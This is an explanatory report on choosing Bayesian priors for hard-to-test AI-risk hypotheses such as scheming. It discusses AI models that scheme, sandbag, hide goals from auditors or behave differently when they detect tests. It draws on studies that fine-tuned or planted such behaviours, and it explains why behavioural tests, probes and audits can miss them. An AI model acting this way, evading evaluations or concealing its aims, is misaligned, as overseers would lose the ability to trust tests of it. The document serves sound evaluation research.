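# Choosing priors for untestable hypotheses in AI risk estimation

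## What a prior is, and when evidence cannot move it

Some AI models pass every test their developers run for dangerous behaviour. Suppose a regulator or board member asks an evaluator how likely it is that one of these models is scheming. Scheming means behaving well in training or testing in order to later gain power or pursue a hidden goal. A hidden goal is an aim that guides a model's behaviour but that its developers did not intend and cannot see in its tested behaviour. A competent schemer would also pass the tests, so a clean record is roughly what we would expect whether or not the model is scheming. The evaluator's answer will therefore depend heavily on how likely scheming seemed before the tests.

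*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether ordinary training methods might produce such models, defines a schemer more narrowly, as a model that understands how its developers train it and aims for high reward in training in order to gain power later for itself or other AIs. This definition excludes models that want reward for its own sake and models that have learned the wrong goal but don't try to game their training. A model of the last kind can still have a hidden goal. For example, a model trained to collect gold coins might have come to value shiny round objects instead, and nobody will notice as long as coins are the only shiny round objects in its world.

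Putting a number on a hypothesis about AI risk takes some Bayesian probability, the part of probability theory that deals with how evidence should change degrees of belief. The prior is the probability someone gives a hypothesis before considering a particular piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability after considering it. The posterior from one piece of evidence then serves as the prior for the next, so a prior can be based on plenty of facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives the example of a doctor making a diagnosis, who should consider how common each disorder is among people like the patient before looking at the test results. The entry also allows priors to reflect simplicity and the availability of a reasonable causal mechanism. For a hypothesis about an AI model, the prior might rest on what the evaluator knows about the training process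 and about earlier models.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule connects the two probabilities. Its most convenient version compares two hypotheses at a time. Write A for "the model is aligned", meaning that it has the aims its developers intended, S for "the model is scheming", and E for the test results. Then

P(A | E) / P(S | E) = ( P(E | A) / P(E | S) ) × ( P(A) / P(S) )

where P(A | E) is the probability of A given E. The left side is the posterior odds of aligned to scheming, and the last term is the prior odds. The term between them is the likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if its rival is true. If the prior odds are 6 to 1 and an aligned model is three times as likely as a schemer to pass some test, then a pass brings the odds to 18 to 1.

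Evidence influences the comparison between hypotheses through the likelihood ratio and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "in no other way". The number of tests, their cost and the ingenuity of their writers matter only to the extent that they change this ratio. With the odds form, the evaluator also doesn't need to calculate the overall probability of the evidence, which is usually hard to do because it is an average over every possible hypothesis, including ones that nobody has thought of.

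To combine several tests, the evaluator multiplies their ratios. Ten tests with a ratio of 2 each give a combined ratio of 1,024, which is enough to overturn most priors. If every test has a ratio of 1, the combined ratio is 1 no matter how many tests there are. So if a schemer would pass every test that an aligned model would pass, testing does not change the odds between them.

The multiplication assumes that test results are independent of one another under each hypothesis. Real test suites often violate this assumption. If all ten tests probe the same kind of request, and the model behaves badly only on another kind, ten passes provide little more evidence than one.

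### Ten clean tests

An evaluator starts with three hypotheses about a model. She gives a 60% probability to the model being aligned, 30% to it being openly misaligned (it has bad aims and doesn't try to hide them), and 10% to it scheming. An aligned model and a schemer would both pass every test, while an openly misaligned model has a 50% chance of failing each test, independently of the others. The model then takes ten tests and passes all of them. A test like these, in which the model shows no misbehaviour, is a clean test.

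She multiplies each prior by the probability of ten straight passes under that hypothesis. Aligned stays at 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, scheming stays at 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and openly misaligned falls to 0.3 × (1/2)^10, or about 0.0003. She then divides each number by their sum, 0.7003, to get the posteriors.

| Clean tests so far | Aligned | Openly misaligned | Scheming | Misaligned in either way | Aligned to scheming |
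|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 40% | 6 to 1 |
| 1 | 70.6% | 17.6% | 11.8% | 29.4% | 6 to 1 |
| 3 | 81.4% | 5.1% | 13.6% | 18.6% | 6 to 1 |
| 5 | 84.6% | 1.3% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 6 to 1 |
| 10 | 85.7% | 0.04% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 6 to 1 |

The openly misaligned hypothesis becomes very unlikely because each pass was only half as likely under it as under either rival, so ten passes cut its odds against each rival to about a thousandth of what they were. This lowers the total probability of misalignment from 40% to about 14%, and a developer would be correct to report that misalignment now looks much less likely.

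The probability of scheming nevertheless rises from 10% to about 14%, even though nothing in the tests pointed to scheming in particular. Probabilities must add up to one, so the 30 points lost by the openly misaligned hypothesis are divided between the other two in proportion to their existing probabilities. Aligned gains nearly 26 points and scheming gains a little over 4. The odds between those two stay at 6 to 1 throughout because both predicted every result with certainty.

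Further testing of this kind is useless, because no number of clean tests can raise the probability of alignment above six sevenths or lower the probability of misalignment below one seventh. The tests so far have changed the make-up of the remaining risk, raising scheming from a quarter of the probability of misalignment to nearly all of it.

The one seventh comes directly from the evaluator's prior. A colleague who began with 69% aligned, 30% openly misaligned and 1% scheming would put scheming at 1.4% after the same ten tests. Another who began at 40%, 30% and 30% would put it at 43%. All three end up agreeing about the openly misaligned hypothesis, and they could have converged on it even if they had disagreed strongly at the start. But they still disagree as much as they did before the tests about the odds of scheming against aligned, and none of them can use the results to show the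 others wrong. This report calls a hypothesis "untestable" when all the evidence obtainable now leaves it at, or very near, its prior odds against some rival, though better tests could change that.

Three hypotheses are too few. They omit Carlsmith's reward seeker and anything nobody has yet imagined. Adding hypotheses would change the percentages in the table but not the 6 to 1 ratio, provided the evaluator took the new hypotheses' share proportionally from both sides of that ratio. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* illustrates this with suspects in a crime, where the rule gives the correct relative odds among three of them however the remaining 8% of probability is spread over everyone else. If the true list is longer than the evaluator's, her percentage for each listed hypothesis is an upper bound.

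### Conservation of expected evidence

Before the first test, the evaluator can work out how each result would change her opinion. She expects a pass with probability 0.85, which is the sum of the aligned share, the scheming share and half of the openly misaligned share. A pass would raise her probability of scheming from 10% to 11.76%. A failure, which has probability 0.15, would lower it to zero, because in this example only an openly misaligned model fails. The average of the two posteriors, weighted by the probability of each result, is 0.85 × 11.76% + 0.15 × 0% = 10%, which is the prior.

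This is no accident of the numbers. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gave the general rule its popular name: the prior must equal the average of the posteriors one expects, each weighted by the probability of the result that would produce it. It follows in one line from splitting the probability of the hypothesis into the cases where the evidence turns up and the cases where it does not:

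P(S) = P(S | pass) × P(pass) + P(S | fail) × P(fail)

A clean result and a failed result on the same test cannot both be evidence for scheming. If one would raise the probability of scheming, the other must lower it.

People do argue as though an observation and its opposite could both support the same hypothesis. Yudkowsky takes his main example from Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. The accusers took an evil life as proof of guilt, but also a good one, since witches try to appear virtuous. They likewise took both fear and calm in prison as proof. The same argument about AI treats a model that fails a test as dangerous and one that passes as clever enough to hide the danger. In an earlier essay, from May 2023, on predictable updating about AI risk, Carlsmith recalls overhearing someone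 in 2018 who was worried about AI and would accept empirical arguments for concern but only a priori arguments for comfort, and he comments that it does not work that way.

A legitimate position sounds almost the same. In the worked example, a failure raises the probability of misalignment to 100%, and a pass raises the probability of scheming. These are different hypotheses, and each obeys the rule, because a pass lowers the probability of misalignment overall and a failure lowers the probability of scheming. The mistake is to switch between them, so that every result seems to make "the risk" worse. An evaluator can guard against this by writing down, before the test, which hypothesis she means and whether each result would raise or lower its probability.

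Whether finding no sign of scheming counts for or against it depends on how likely that result is under the other hypotheses. A clean test raises the probability of scheming if a schemer is more likely to pass than the average model, weighting each hypothesis by its current probability, and lowers it if a schemer is less likely to pass. Suppose that schemers slip in 5% of tests, with everything else as before. The first three clean tests still raise the probability of scheming, to 11.9%, because their main effect is to make open misalignment less likely. After ten clean tests, the probability has fallen to 9.1%, just below the prior, and the odds of aligned to scheming have gone from 6 to 1 to about 10 to 1. After fifty, the probability of scheming is about 1.3%.

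So clean test results are evidence against scheming, but their strength depends on the slip rate, which nobody has measured for a capable schemer. If a schemer slips once in a thousand tests, ten clean results raise the odds against scheming only from 6 to 1 to about 6.06 to 1.

Clean test results can also slightly raise the probability of scheming. If aligned models fail 2% of tests through clumsiness, while schemers are careful enough never to fail, then ten clean results lower the odds that a model is aligned rather than scheming from 6 to 1 to about 4.9 to 1. Anyone who argues on these grounds that a spotless record is suspicious must also count an occasional clumsy failure as evidence against scheming, or give up the argument.

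#### Predictable updates

Conservation of expected evidence allows someone to predict which way new evidence will probably move her. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. She should be 99% sure that her confidence will rise to 100%. The 1% chance that it falls to zero balances this small rise, so her expected confidence stays at 99%. The evaluator with ten tests ahead of her is in a similar position. There is a 70% chance that the model passes all ten and her probability of scheming rises to 14.3%, and a 30% chance that it fails at least one and the probability drops to zero.

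Carlsmith points out that nobody should give more than a 1/x chance to their own probability growing x-fold, which means at most 50% for a doubling and 10% for a tenfold increase. This is because the average of the posteriors, weighted by their chances, has to equal the prior. If a tenfold rise had a 20% chance, that outcome alone would contribute twice the prior to the average, and the other outcomes couldn't bring it back down because no posterior can be negative. With the ten clean tests, the probability of scheming rises by a factor of 1.43, and the chance of that rise is exactly the maximum allowed, 1/1.43, or 70%.

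This gives a way to check a prior that no test can check directly. The evaluator asks what she would believe after each possible result, averages those beliefs weighted by how likely each result is, and compares the average with her prior. Carlsmith uses the example of a forecast about GPT-6, then a hypothetical model. Someone thinks the model is 80% likely to be "scary smart", and would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Her probability today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. If she answers 10% when asked outright, at least one of her numbers is wrong.

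He had made an error of this kind himself. In an earlier report, he had put the probability of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the probability of the relevant AI systems being built by then at 65%. These figures implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such systems did exist. When he imagined facing machines that were much better than humans at science and strategy, he expected that he would put the risk well above 8%, and he soon more than doubled his overall estimate.

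The check can reveal a mismatch between someone's prior and their planned reactions to evidence, but not which of the two to change. The three evaluators all pass it, despite starting at 1%, 10% and 30% for scheming. Carlsmith also warns against taking old numbers too seriously. A probability given on demand rarely came with a worked-out plan for revising it, and if it was simply too low, he thinks it better to say "oops" and change it than to stay near it for consistency.

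### Four things people call untestable

In arguments about AI risk, "untestable" covers at least four complaints, and they call for different responses.

One reason evidence may be unable to move a prior is that the claim is impossible to test, even in principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two hypotheses differ in empirical content only if they give different probabilities to some possible observation. If they don't, the likelihood ratio is 1 for all possible evidence. An example would be the claim that a model has a secret goal that would never affect its behaviour or its internal workings. Scheming is testable in principle, since a schemer that never acted on its goal, whatever opportunities it had, would hardly be worth worrying about. Its behaviour is supposed to differ from an aligned model's eventually, and its internal workings presumably differ already.

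A second complaint is vagueness. "The model isn't really on our side" gives no probability of passing or failing any particular test, so there is no likelihood ratio to compute. Bayes' rule is useful only if someone can calculate these ratios or at least put reasonable bounds on them. The remedy is to restate the claim more precisely, as two published estimates of scheming do, both at about 25%. Carlsmith's estimate concerns a goal-directed model of somewhat better than human ability that understands its own situation, is trained by specified methods on long real-world tasks, and does well in training in substantial part as a strategy for gaining power. Greenblatt's, in *How will we update about scheming?* (2025), concerns the first AIs capable of making top human experts obsolete. These definitions make it reasonably clear what a disagreement with either figure would be about.

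Two other cases matter most here. In both, the hypothesis is clear enough and has a true answer, but the answer is not available when someone needs it.

In one of them, current tools cannot carry out the test. Carlsmith notes that a schemer pretends to be aligned on the very tests meant to reveal its motives, and that the problem is worst when developers lack non-behavioural evidence, such as evidence from interpretability tools that would let them follow a model's internal reasoning. Formal proofs even show that, under some assumptions, behavioural tests cannot distinguish the hypotheses. The likelihood ratio of 1 is then a property of the test rather than the hypothesis, and a new instrument could give a different ratio. An evaluator who calls scheming untestable in this sense should be able to name the missing instrument.

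In the other case, the test exists but its result comes too late. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace. A woman in a boat heading down a river thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile down will say so. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her, and otherwise it is small enough to survive. Her chance of dying is therefore 8% at the start, and it rises to 10% if she reaches the one-mile mark and sees no sign.

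The arithmetic is the same as for the ten clean tests. "No waterfall" is ruled out, as "openly misaligned" was, and its 20% is split between the two remaining hypotheses in proportion to their probabilities. The odds of a small waterfall to a big one are 9 to 1 both before and after the mark, because the missing sign was equally likely with either. She can find out which it is only by reaching the waterfall. Carlsmith stresses that this requires a lot, since she must be unable to hear the difference between a big waterfall and a small one while there is still time to reach the bank. He doubts that AI risk as a whole is like that and expects at least some clues to arrive early. Scheming in particular could plausibly be like that, because a model waiting for a good opportunity has reason to give no sign until it has one, and the decision to deploy it has to come before then.

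## Checking whether any available evidence bears on a hidden goal

Many hypotheses that people call untestable are only weakly tested, and weak evidence can add up over many independent results. So before an evaluator relies on her prior alone, she should check whether any evidence she can get would be more or less likely if the model had a hidden goal. If so, she should estimate the likelihood ratio of each finding.

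### Identification

In statistics, a quantity is identified if unlimited data of the available kind would determine its value. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) defines two values of a parameter as observationally equivalent if they give the same probabilities to all possible data. A quantity is then identified if it is the same for any two equivalent values.

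Suppose a survey asks couples only for their joint income. Enough replies would identify the average joint income but not how much each partner earns, because many different splits would produce the same replies. Individual earnings are still partially identified, since neither partner can earn more than the total. A million more replies to the same question would not narrow the range of possible splits, but a few hundred replies to a second question might identify the actual split.

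When an evaluator tests a model, the unknown parameter is whatever determines how the model would behave in every situation, and the data are what she can observe. She wants to know whether "this model has a hidden goal" is identified.

### When behavioural tests cannot tell

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, answers whether tests that record only what a model does can provide evidence about a hidden goal. The argument begins with a test regime, which is a finite procedure such as a benchmark or a red-teaming exercise (where testers try to provoke misbehaviour). The evaluator sees a finite set of the possible exchanges with the model.

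The next concept is a signal that a test is under way, which can be anything the model can detect that correlates with testing, such as a phrase in its instructions, the style of the questions or an unusually tidy environment. A model is evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on such a signal. This definition doesn't require conscious recognition or a reliable signal. It covers both a model that uses the signal to pursue another aim and one that simply breaks down when the format is unfamiliar, because the two can look alike in tests.

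A hypothesis, written θ, is a complete account of how the model would respond to any exchange and any signal. Each hypothesis gives a probability to every set of test results. All the hypotheses that give the same probabilities as the true one form what Santos-Grueiro calls the indistinguishability set.

The theorem assumes that the evaluator sees only behaviour, and only on the finite set; that the space of hypotheses includes models whose behaviour depends on the signal; and that two hypotheses, θ and θ′, agree on everything the tests can reach but differ somewhere else. Under these assumptions, no behavioural test in the regime can tell θ from θ′.

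The proof writes out the probability of an exchange h in which the evaluator sends inputs o and the model takes actions a:

P_θ(h) = ∫ P(z | E) × ∏ P(o_i | h_{i−1}) × π_θ(a_i | h_{i−1}, o_i, z) dz

Here P(z | E) is the probability of signal z in test regime E, the second factor describes the evaluator's choices, and π_θ gives the probability of each of the model's actions. Only π_θ depends on the hypothesis, and it is the same under θ and θ′ throughout the tests. Every possible set of results therefore has the same probability under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio between them is always 1.

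The conclusion follows almost immediately from the third assumption, which grants that two hypotheses agree wherever the evaluator can look. The theorem is useful mainly because it makes its assumptions explicit, so an evaluator can see where they might not hold. She cannot run infinitely many tests, but she can choose tests that rule out particular rival hypotheses, and she can examine more than behaviour. The assumption of a rich hypothesis space is harder to avoid, since it fails only for very limited systems, such as ones without memory, and large language models are not among them.

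The theorem also doesn't establish which members of the set deserve any probability. It shows that tests cannot exclude every conceivable hidden goal, but they might still exclude some of the goals that training is likely to produce. For example, a schemer that slips in 5% of tests is outside the set, and ordinary testing will eventually catch it. Santos-Grueiro likewise denies both that behavioural tests are useless and that good behaviour implies deception.

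#### How much the signal gives away

How far a model's behaviour in tests can differ from its behaviour in use depends on how well it can tell the two apart. Let R stand for the regime, either testing or deployment, with equal probability. The mutual information I(Z; R) measures how much the signal reveals about the regime, and is zero if it reveals nothing. Because the model can react to the regime only through the signal, Santos-Grueiro derives

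V ≤ √( 2 × I(Z; R) )

where V is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model gives to any set of actions in testing and in deployment. If the signal carries 0.005 nats of information (a perfect signal would carry about 0.69), V is at most 0.1. An action that turns up in 1% of tests could then turn up in at most 11% of cases in deployment.

This bound is more useful for common misbehaviour than for rare disasters. Guaranteeing a difference of at most one in a thousand would require the signal to carry no more than 0.0000005 nats, and an evaluator would struggle to verify that so little information had leaked.

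#### A toy world and a small language model

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with a simulated agent crossing a grid that contains deadly lava. Blue guardrails always mark the safe bridge in tests but appear only half the time in deployment. A robust agent avoids the lava with or without guardrails, while a conditional agent takes the safe path when it detects guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. Over 100,000 episodes for each agent in each setting, the robust agent failed in 0.009% of tests and the conditional agent in 0.008%. In deployment, the robust agent failed 0.024% of the time and the conditional agent 48.4%.

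These rates imply that a few observations outside the test regime are stronger evidence than any number inside it. The likelihood ratio for a clean test is almost exactly 1. One clean run in deployment favours the robust agent by 1.9 to 1, and ten favour it by about 740 to 1. A single failure in deployment favours the conditional agent by about 2,000 to 1.

A third agent in the simulation relies on the guardrails to navigate and fails without them through incompetence. A failure in deployment is equally consistent with this agent and the one that prefers short cuts. So even the decisive observation can only distinguish robust behaviour from the other two kinds, and doesn't show that a hidden goal caused the failure.

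Santos-Grueiro also built a real example by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, a small open language model, to give one harmless label when its instructions indicated an evaluation and another when they indicated deployment. On new prompts with the training signals, the model gave the intended label 100% of the time. With 2,880 reworded signals that kept the same meaning, the figure fell to 15.9%.

The breakdown of this 84-point drop suggests that rewording mostly broke the model's switch, rather than uncovering a working one that the tests had missed. In two thirds of the reworded cases the model gave neither label, and 959 of the 960 labels it did give were the evaluation label, whichever setting the instructions described. Santos-Grueiro reads the drop as a measure of how poorly test behaviour reveals the model's underlying policy, but an auditor who had varied the wording would have noticed that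 something was odd about this model.

The demonstration does show that an existing language model can hold a policy of this kind, and that ordinary fine-tuning on about 1,500 examples can produce it. Santos-Grueiro takes this as a reply to people who expect training to favour simpler models without such conditions. It only partly answers them, because the training data explicitly rewarded both behaviours, so the result gives little evidence about how often such a policy arises without examples of it. The model also had no hidden goal, since no aim connected its two labels.

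### What data can do to an unidentified quantity

Statisticians meet unidentified quantities all the time, and Bayes' rule treats them in a predictable way. Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, splits the unknowns into φ, which the data inform, and λ, which affects the data only through φ. Then, for any data D,

P(λ | φ, D) = P(λ | φ)

More data sharpen the estimate of the identified part, φ, but the distribution of the unidentified part given any value of φ stays the same as in the prior.

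Gustafson's main example is an HIV survey that took blood from 787 people. Of the results, 699 were negative, 52 were positive and 36 were missing. If every possible share of positives among the missing results, from 0% to 100%, seemed equally likely before the survey, every share remains equally likely afterwards. Prevalence among the people surveyed could be anywhere between 6.6% and 11.2%, and a larger survey with the same proportion of missing results would leave a range just as wide.

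#### Indirect learning

Data can change beliefs about an unidentified quantity, λ, when the prior links it to an identified one, φ. Florens and Simoni explain, following a distinction that Poirier stressed in 1998, that learning φ changes which values of λ are plausible, even though the data may provide no further information about λ once φ is known.

The behavior of other models from the same training process might be evidence about whether a model has a hidden goal. Suppose an evaluator thinks a developer's process is equally likely to be careless or careful. She expects 20% of models from a careless process to be schemers, and 2% from a careful one, so her initial probability that the model is a schemer is 11%. Then she learns whether other models from the same process openly cheat on coding tasks, which she expects from 80% of careless processes and 10% of careful ones. If they cheat,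 her probability that the process is careless rises to 89% and her probability of scheming rises to 18%. If they don't, these probabilities fall to 18% and 5.3%.

She has learned something about scheming without observing any. But she supplied the 20% and the 2% herself, and the cheating didn't test either figure. A colleague who thinks open cheating is unrelated to scheming would stay at 11%, and neither of them could use these results to correct the other.

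Indirect learning can also be an accident of how someone wrote down the prior. Gustafson compares two models of the HIV survey, one assuming that results went missing at random and one allowing any pattern. A survey with missing results can't test the missing-at-random assumption by itself. Yet when he gives the two models equal weight, the data raise the weight on the first from 50% to 79%.

This is because his two priors made different predictions about how many results would be missing. The flexible model's prior treated shares near one half as most likely, while the second model's prior treated all shares as equally likely. With a very large sample, the ratio in favour of the second model approaches 1 / (6p(1 − p)), where p is the share missing. The actual share was under 5%, so the survey favoured the second model, even though it contained no information about why results were missing.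 This ratio never falls below two thirds, so even if the assumption were completely false, no amount of data would count heavily against it.

If an evaluator's probability of scheming changes after evidence that shouldn't affect it, she can check why. If the change comes from something she believes, such as a common cause in training, she can keep it. If it comes from a formula chosen for convenience, she should change the formula. She can't tell which from the calculation alone. Florens and Simoni recall Lindley's remark that a lack of identification causes no real difficulty for Bayesian methods, since a proper prior (one whose probabilities add up to one) always yields a posterior. That is true of the arithmetic, but the posterior looks the same whether the data or the prior produced it.

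#### Why opinions need not converge

A common defence of subjective priors is that people who share enough evidence will come to agree. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) works through a standard case, in which someone estimates an unknown mean from n measurements, each with a variance of 1. If her prior has variance τ², her posterior has variance 1 / (1/τ² + n), which shrinks towards zero as measurements accumulate. Two people whose priors have variance 1 and are centred on −3 and 3 start 6 units apart. After the same 100 measurements, their estimates are about 0.06 apart.

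Two people estimating a mean from the same measurements converge because each possible mean predicts different measurements. Theorems that guarantee agreement about a hypothesis need a similar condition, that different possibilities predict different data, as well as priors that do not rule out the truth from the start. A hidden goal that leaves test results unchanged does not meet the first condition. With unlimited data, each person would learn the true value of φ, the quantities that affect test results, but her belief about the hidden goal λ would still be her own prior for λ given that value. If those priors differ, the two people will still disagree about λ.

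Evaluators with different priors can still agree about what they will observe. The three evaluators who put the probability of scheming at 1%, 10% and 30% before their ten clean tests all expect the eleventh to be clean too. Someone who saw only their forecasts would wrongly conclude that they held the same view of the model.

### Auditors looking for something planted

The theorem does not rule out evidence from outside a fixed set of behavioural tests. To test how useful such evidence is, researchers plant a goal or habit in a model and ask auditors to find it. In a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams detected a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the reward process. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), who report this result in *AuditBench*, then built a much larger set of targets.

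AuditBench has 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or praising the work of researchers at one company. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from fictional documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for the rest. The auditor, an AI agent, questioned each model with various extra tools and finished with ten guesses. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

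The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which had a second model write many varied openings of raw text for the target to continue, raised the rate to 58.0%. Results varied widely with how the researchers had trained the target. The best tool reached 86.6% on the easiest group, while tools averaged 22.2% on the hardest, where none beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

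An evaluator can use these rates to set upper limits on how strongly an unsuccessful audit counts as evidence against a hidden goal. Suppose that a real hidden goal is as easy to find as the planted behaviours, that she could confirm a correct guess, and that auditors never report a hidden goal in a model without one. Then an unsuccessful audit multiplies the odds that there is no hidden goal by 1 divided by the auditor's miss rate.

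| Targets and tools | Success rate | Largest ratio from finding nothing | Odds of no hidden goal, starting at 6 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest group, best tool | 86.6% | 7.5 | 45 to 1 |
| All targets, best tool | 58.0% | 2.4 | 14 to 1 |
| All targets, conversation only | 35.5% | 1.6 | 9.3 to 1 |
| Hardest group, average tool | 22.2% | 1.3 | 7.7 to 1 |

These ratios differ from 1, so audits are worth doing. But we can't multiply the ratios from repeats of the same audit, because an auditor who misses a behaviour once is likely to miss it again for the same reason.

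The assumptions are also generous. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark measures how often auditors identify a real behaviour, but not how often they would report one in a model that has none. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely in training. For example, one model gave only praise to researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary questioning rarely revealed this. When a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The training data had left a trace of the condition, but a goal that nobody planted might not leave one.

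#### Innocent models in the line-up

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) did include innocent models. One team produced five models and trained two of them to sandbag, or hide their abilities, on certain evaluations. The other three performed as well as they could but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team then had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging.

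The audit flagged one of the two sandbaggers and all three innocent models. Taken literally, these results make a flag twice as likely for an innocent model as for a guilty one, so a flag should have lowered the evaluator's probability of sandbagging. Five models are too few to support any such ratio, and the first team had designed the innocent ones to mislead. But the game shows how an audit can flag half the guilty models without its flags being evidence of guilt.

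In a second phase, the auditors could also train the models. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging as well, so the auditors still got only two of the five right. Taylor and colleagues conclude that training is currently a better way to remove sandbagging than to detect it. Removing it may be enough for someone who needs to know what a model can do, but it doesn't help determine the model's goals.

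### Looking inside the model

Two models that act alike may compute their actions differently, so internal evidence can distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same behaviour. Researchers usually look for this evidence with a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect some property from a model's activations, the intermediate numbers its network computes.

*AgentDecept* (2026) reports that its probe detected 56.8% of runs in which agents falsified their work under pressure, at a threshold that gave false alarms on 2% of neutral turns. Dividing these rates gives a ratio of 28 to 1, which overstates the evidence from an alarm because the first rate counts whole runs and the second counts single turns. If turns were independent, an honest run of 20 turns would trigger at least one alarm about a third of the time, so an alarm would be only about 1.7 times as likely in a falsifying run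 as in an honest one. At a stricter threshold, with false alarms on 1% of turns, the probe detected only 18.9% of falsifying runs.

The experiment has a more basic limit as evidence about hidden goals. Gemini agents produced the runs, but the activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it replayed the records. The probe could therefore detect only what GLM-4.7-Flash could extract from the records, and two agents with identical records would get identical scores even if their goals differed. To distinguish them, a probe has to use activations from the suspected model itself.

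Even then, researchers have to know that the probe works. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) identifies this as the main obstacle. To measure how often a detector fires on deceptive and honest models, researchers need cases they can confidently label as one or the other. The paper argues that such cases do not yet exist for strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something.

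A model that appears to deceive may not be trying to mislead anyone. It may have learned a reflex, as when researchers train a model to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice. Such a model probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. It may be playing a role, since experimenters often get models to deceive by placing them in a story that calls for it. Or a prompt meant to make the model lie may instead change what it treats as true, so that its false statement is sincere.

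Researchers have proposed getting around this by trying to detect falsehoods rather than intentions, taking labels from a model's written reasoning, training models to deceive, collecting cases from real use, or hoping that detectors built on simple cases carry over to complicated ones. Smith and colleagues think these approaches are worth pursuing but insufficient alone. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a later study of probes for truth, has a similar difficulty because its probe-fitting method needs labelled examples of deception, which someone monitoring a model that has never been caught deceiving may not have.

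Without these labels, nobody can measure either probability in the likelihood ratio for scheming. An alarm may well be good evidence, but an evaluator who assigns it a ratio of 28 is relying on her opinion of how far a result about falsified work applies to hidden goals.

### What models write about themselves

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model wrote that it was behaving well until it could escape oversight, and nothing in its instructions invited this, that statement would be much more likely to come from a schemer than from an aligned model. Reasoning that reveals no such plan is harder to interpret. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which models often switched their answer to match a hint, but acknowledged the hint in their written reasoning only 20% to 30% of the time. If a schemer's reasoning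 similarly revealed its plan 25% of the time, and an aligned model's never did, finding no plan would favour alignment by 1.33 to 1. A schemer with reason to hide its plan would probably reveal it less often, so finding no plan would be even weaker evidence of alignment.

A confession is weak evidence of a hidden goal, because models without one sometimes confess too. In its instructions for an auditor, *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) warns that a model with no planted behaviour still invents a "goal" under certain prompts. These invented goals tend to be generic and to change from one answer to the next, so consistency across many answers is better evidence than any one admission. Pressure doesn't help, because it can raise the rate of confession both in models with a hidden goal and in models without one. The interrogation prompts in *Telling FIBS*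 (2026) include an assurance that the model can safely reveal its goal and a claim that the questioner has already published findings about it, and a model without a hidden goal might play along with either.

### Evaluation awareness

A clean test result is weaker evidence against a hidden goal if the model can recognise tests, and current models often can. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites evidence that leading models distinguish records of evaluations from records of real use substantially better than chance. It also distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so, and acting on it, which people often confuse.

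How often models remark that they are being tested varies widely. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such remarks extremely rare in its own test environments, but cautions that models are probably sometimes aware without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in one open model family, these remarks were negligible during initial training, rose with fine-tuning on examples, fell with training on preferences, and rose again with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Extending that last stage roughly doubled them. The paper also describes a study of 37 open models from seven families, which found that training to follow instructions, rather than size, drove the models' ability to detect tests, and that this ability mostly tracked the format of the benchmark.

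Researchers disagree about whether awareness changes behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes one study in which open reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little causal effect on their behaviour, and another in which such remarks made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. In a third experiment it describes, fine-tuning on documents about how evaluations work made models score as safer without any remarks about testing. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model didn't recognise a test just because it didn't mention it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) trains a model to mark its awareness with an otherwise meaningless symbol, giving researchers a known case for trying out detection methods.

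A remark such as "this looks like a test" is poor evidence of a hidden goal, because an aligned model that knows a lot about AI would make it too. The remark mainly weakens the test in which it appears, by pushing that test's likelihood ratio towards 1.

Researchers can get stronger evidence by changing whether a model recognises a test and observing how its behaviour changes. Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations to suppress signs that it recognised a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* reports that the model then became more likely, in some cases, to take misaligned actions in scenarios designed to tempt it. This is evidence against the hypothesis that the model behaved equally well with or without that awareness. It is much weaker evidence about whether the model is scheming or is just more careful in anything that resembles a test. Altering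 activations can also produce false signs of misalignment. In AuditBench, models that the auditors steered towards honesty often admitted to misalignment they did not have.

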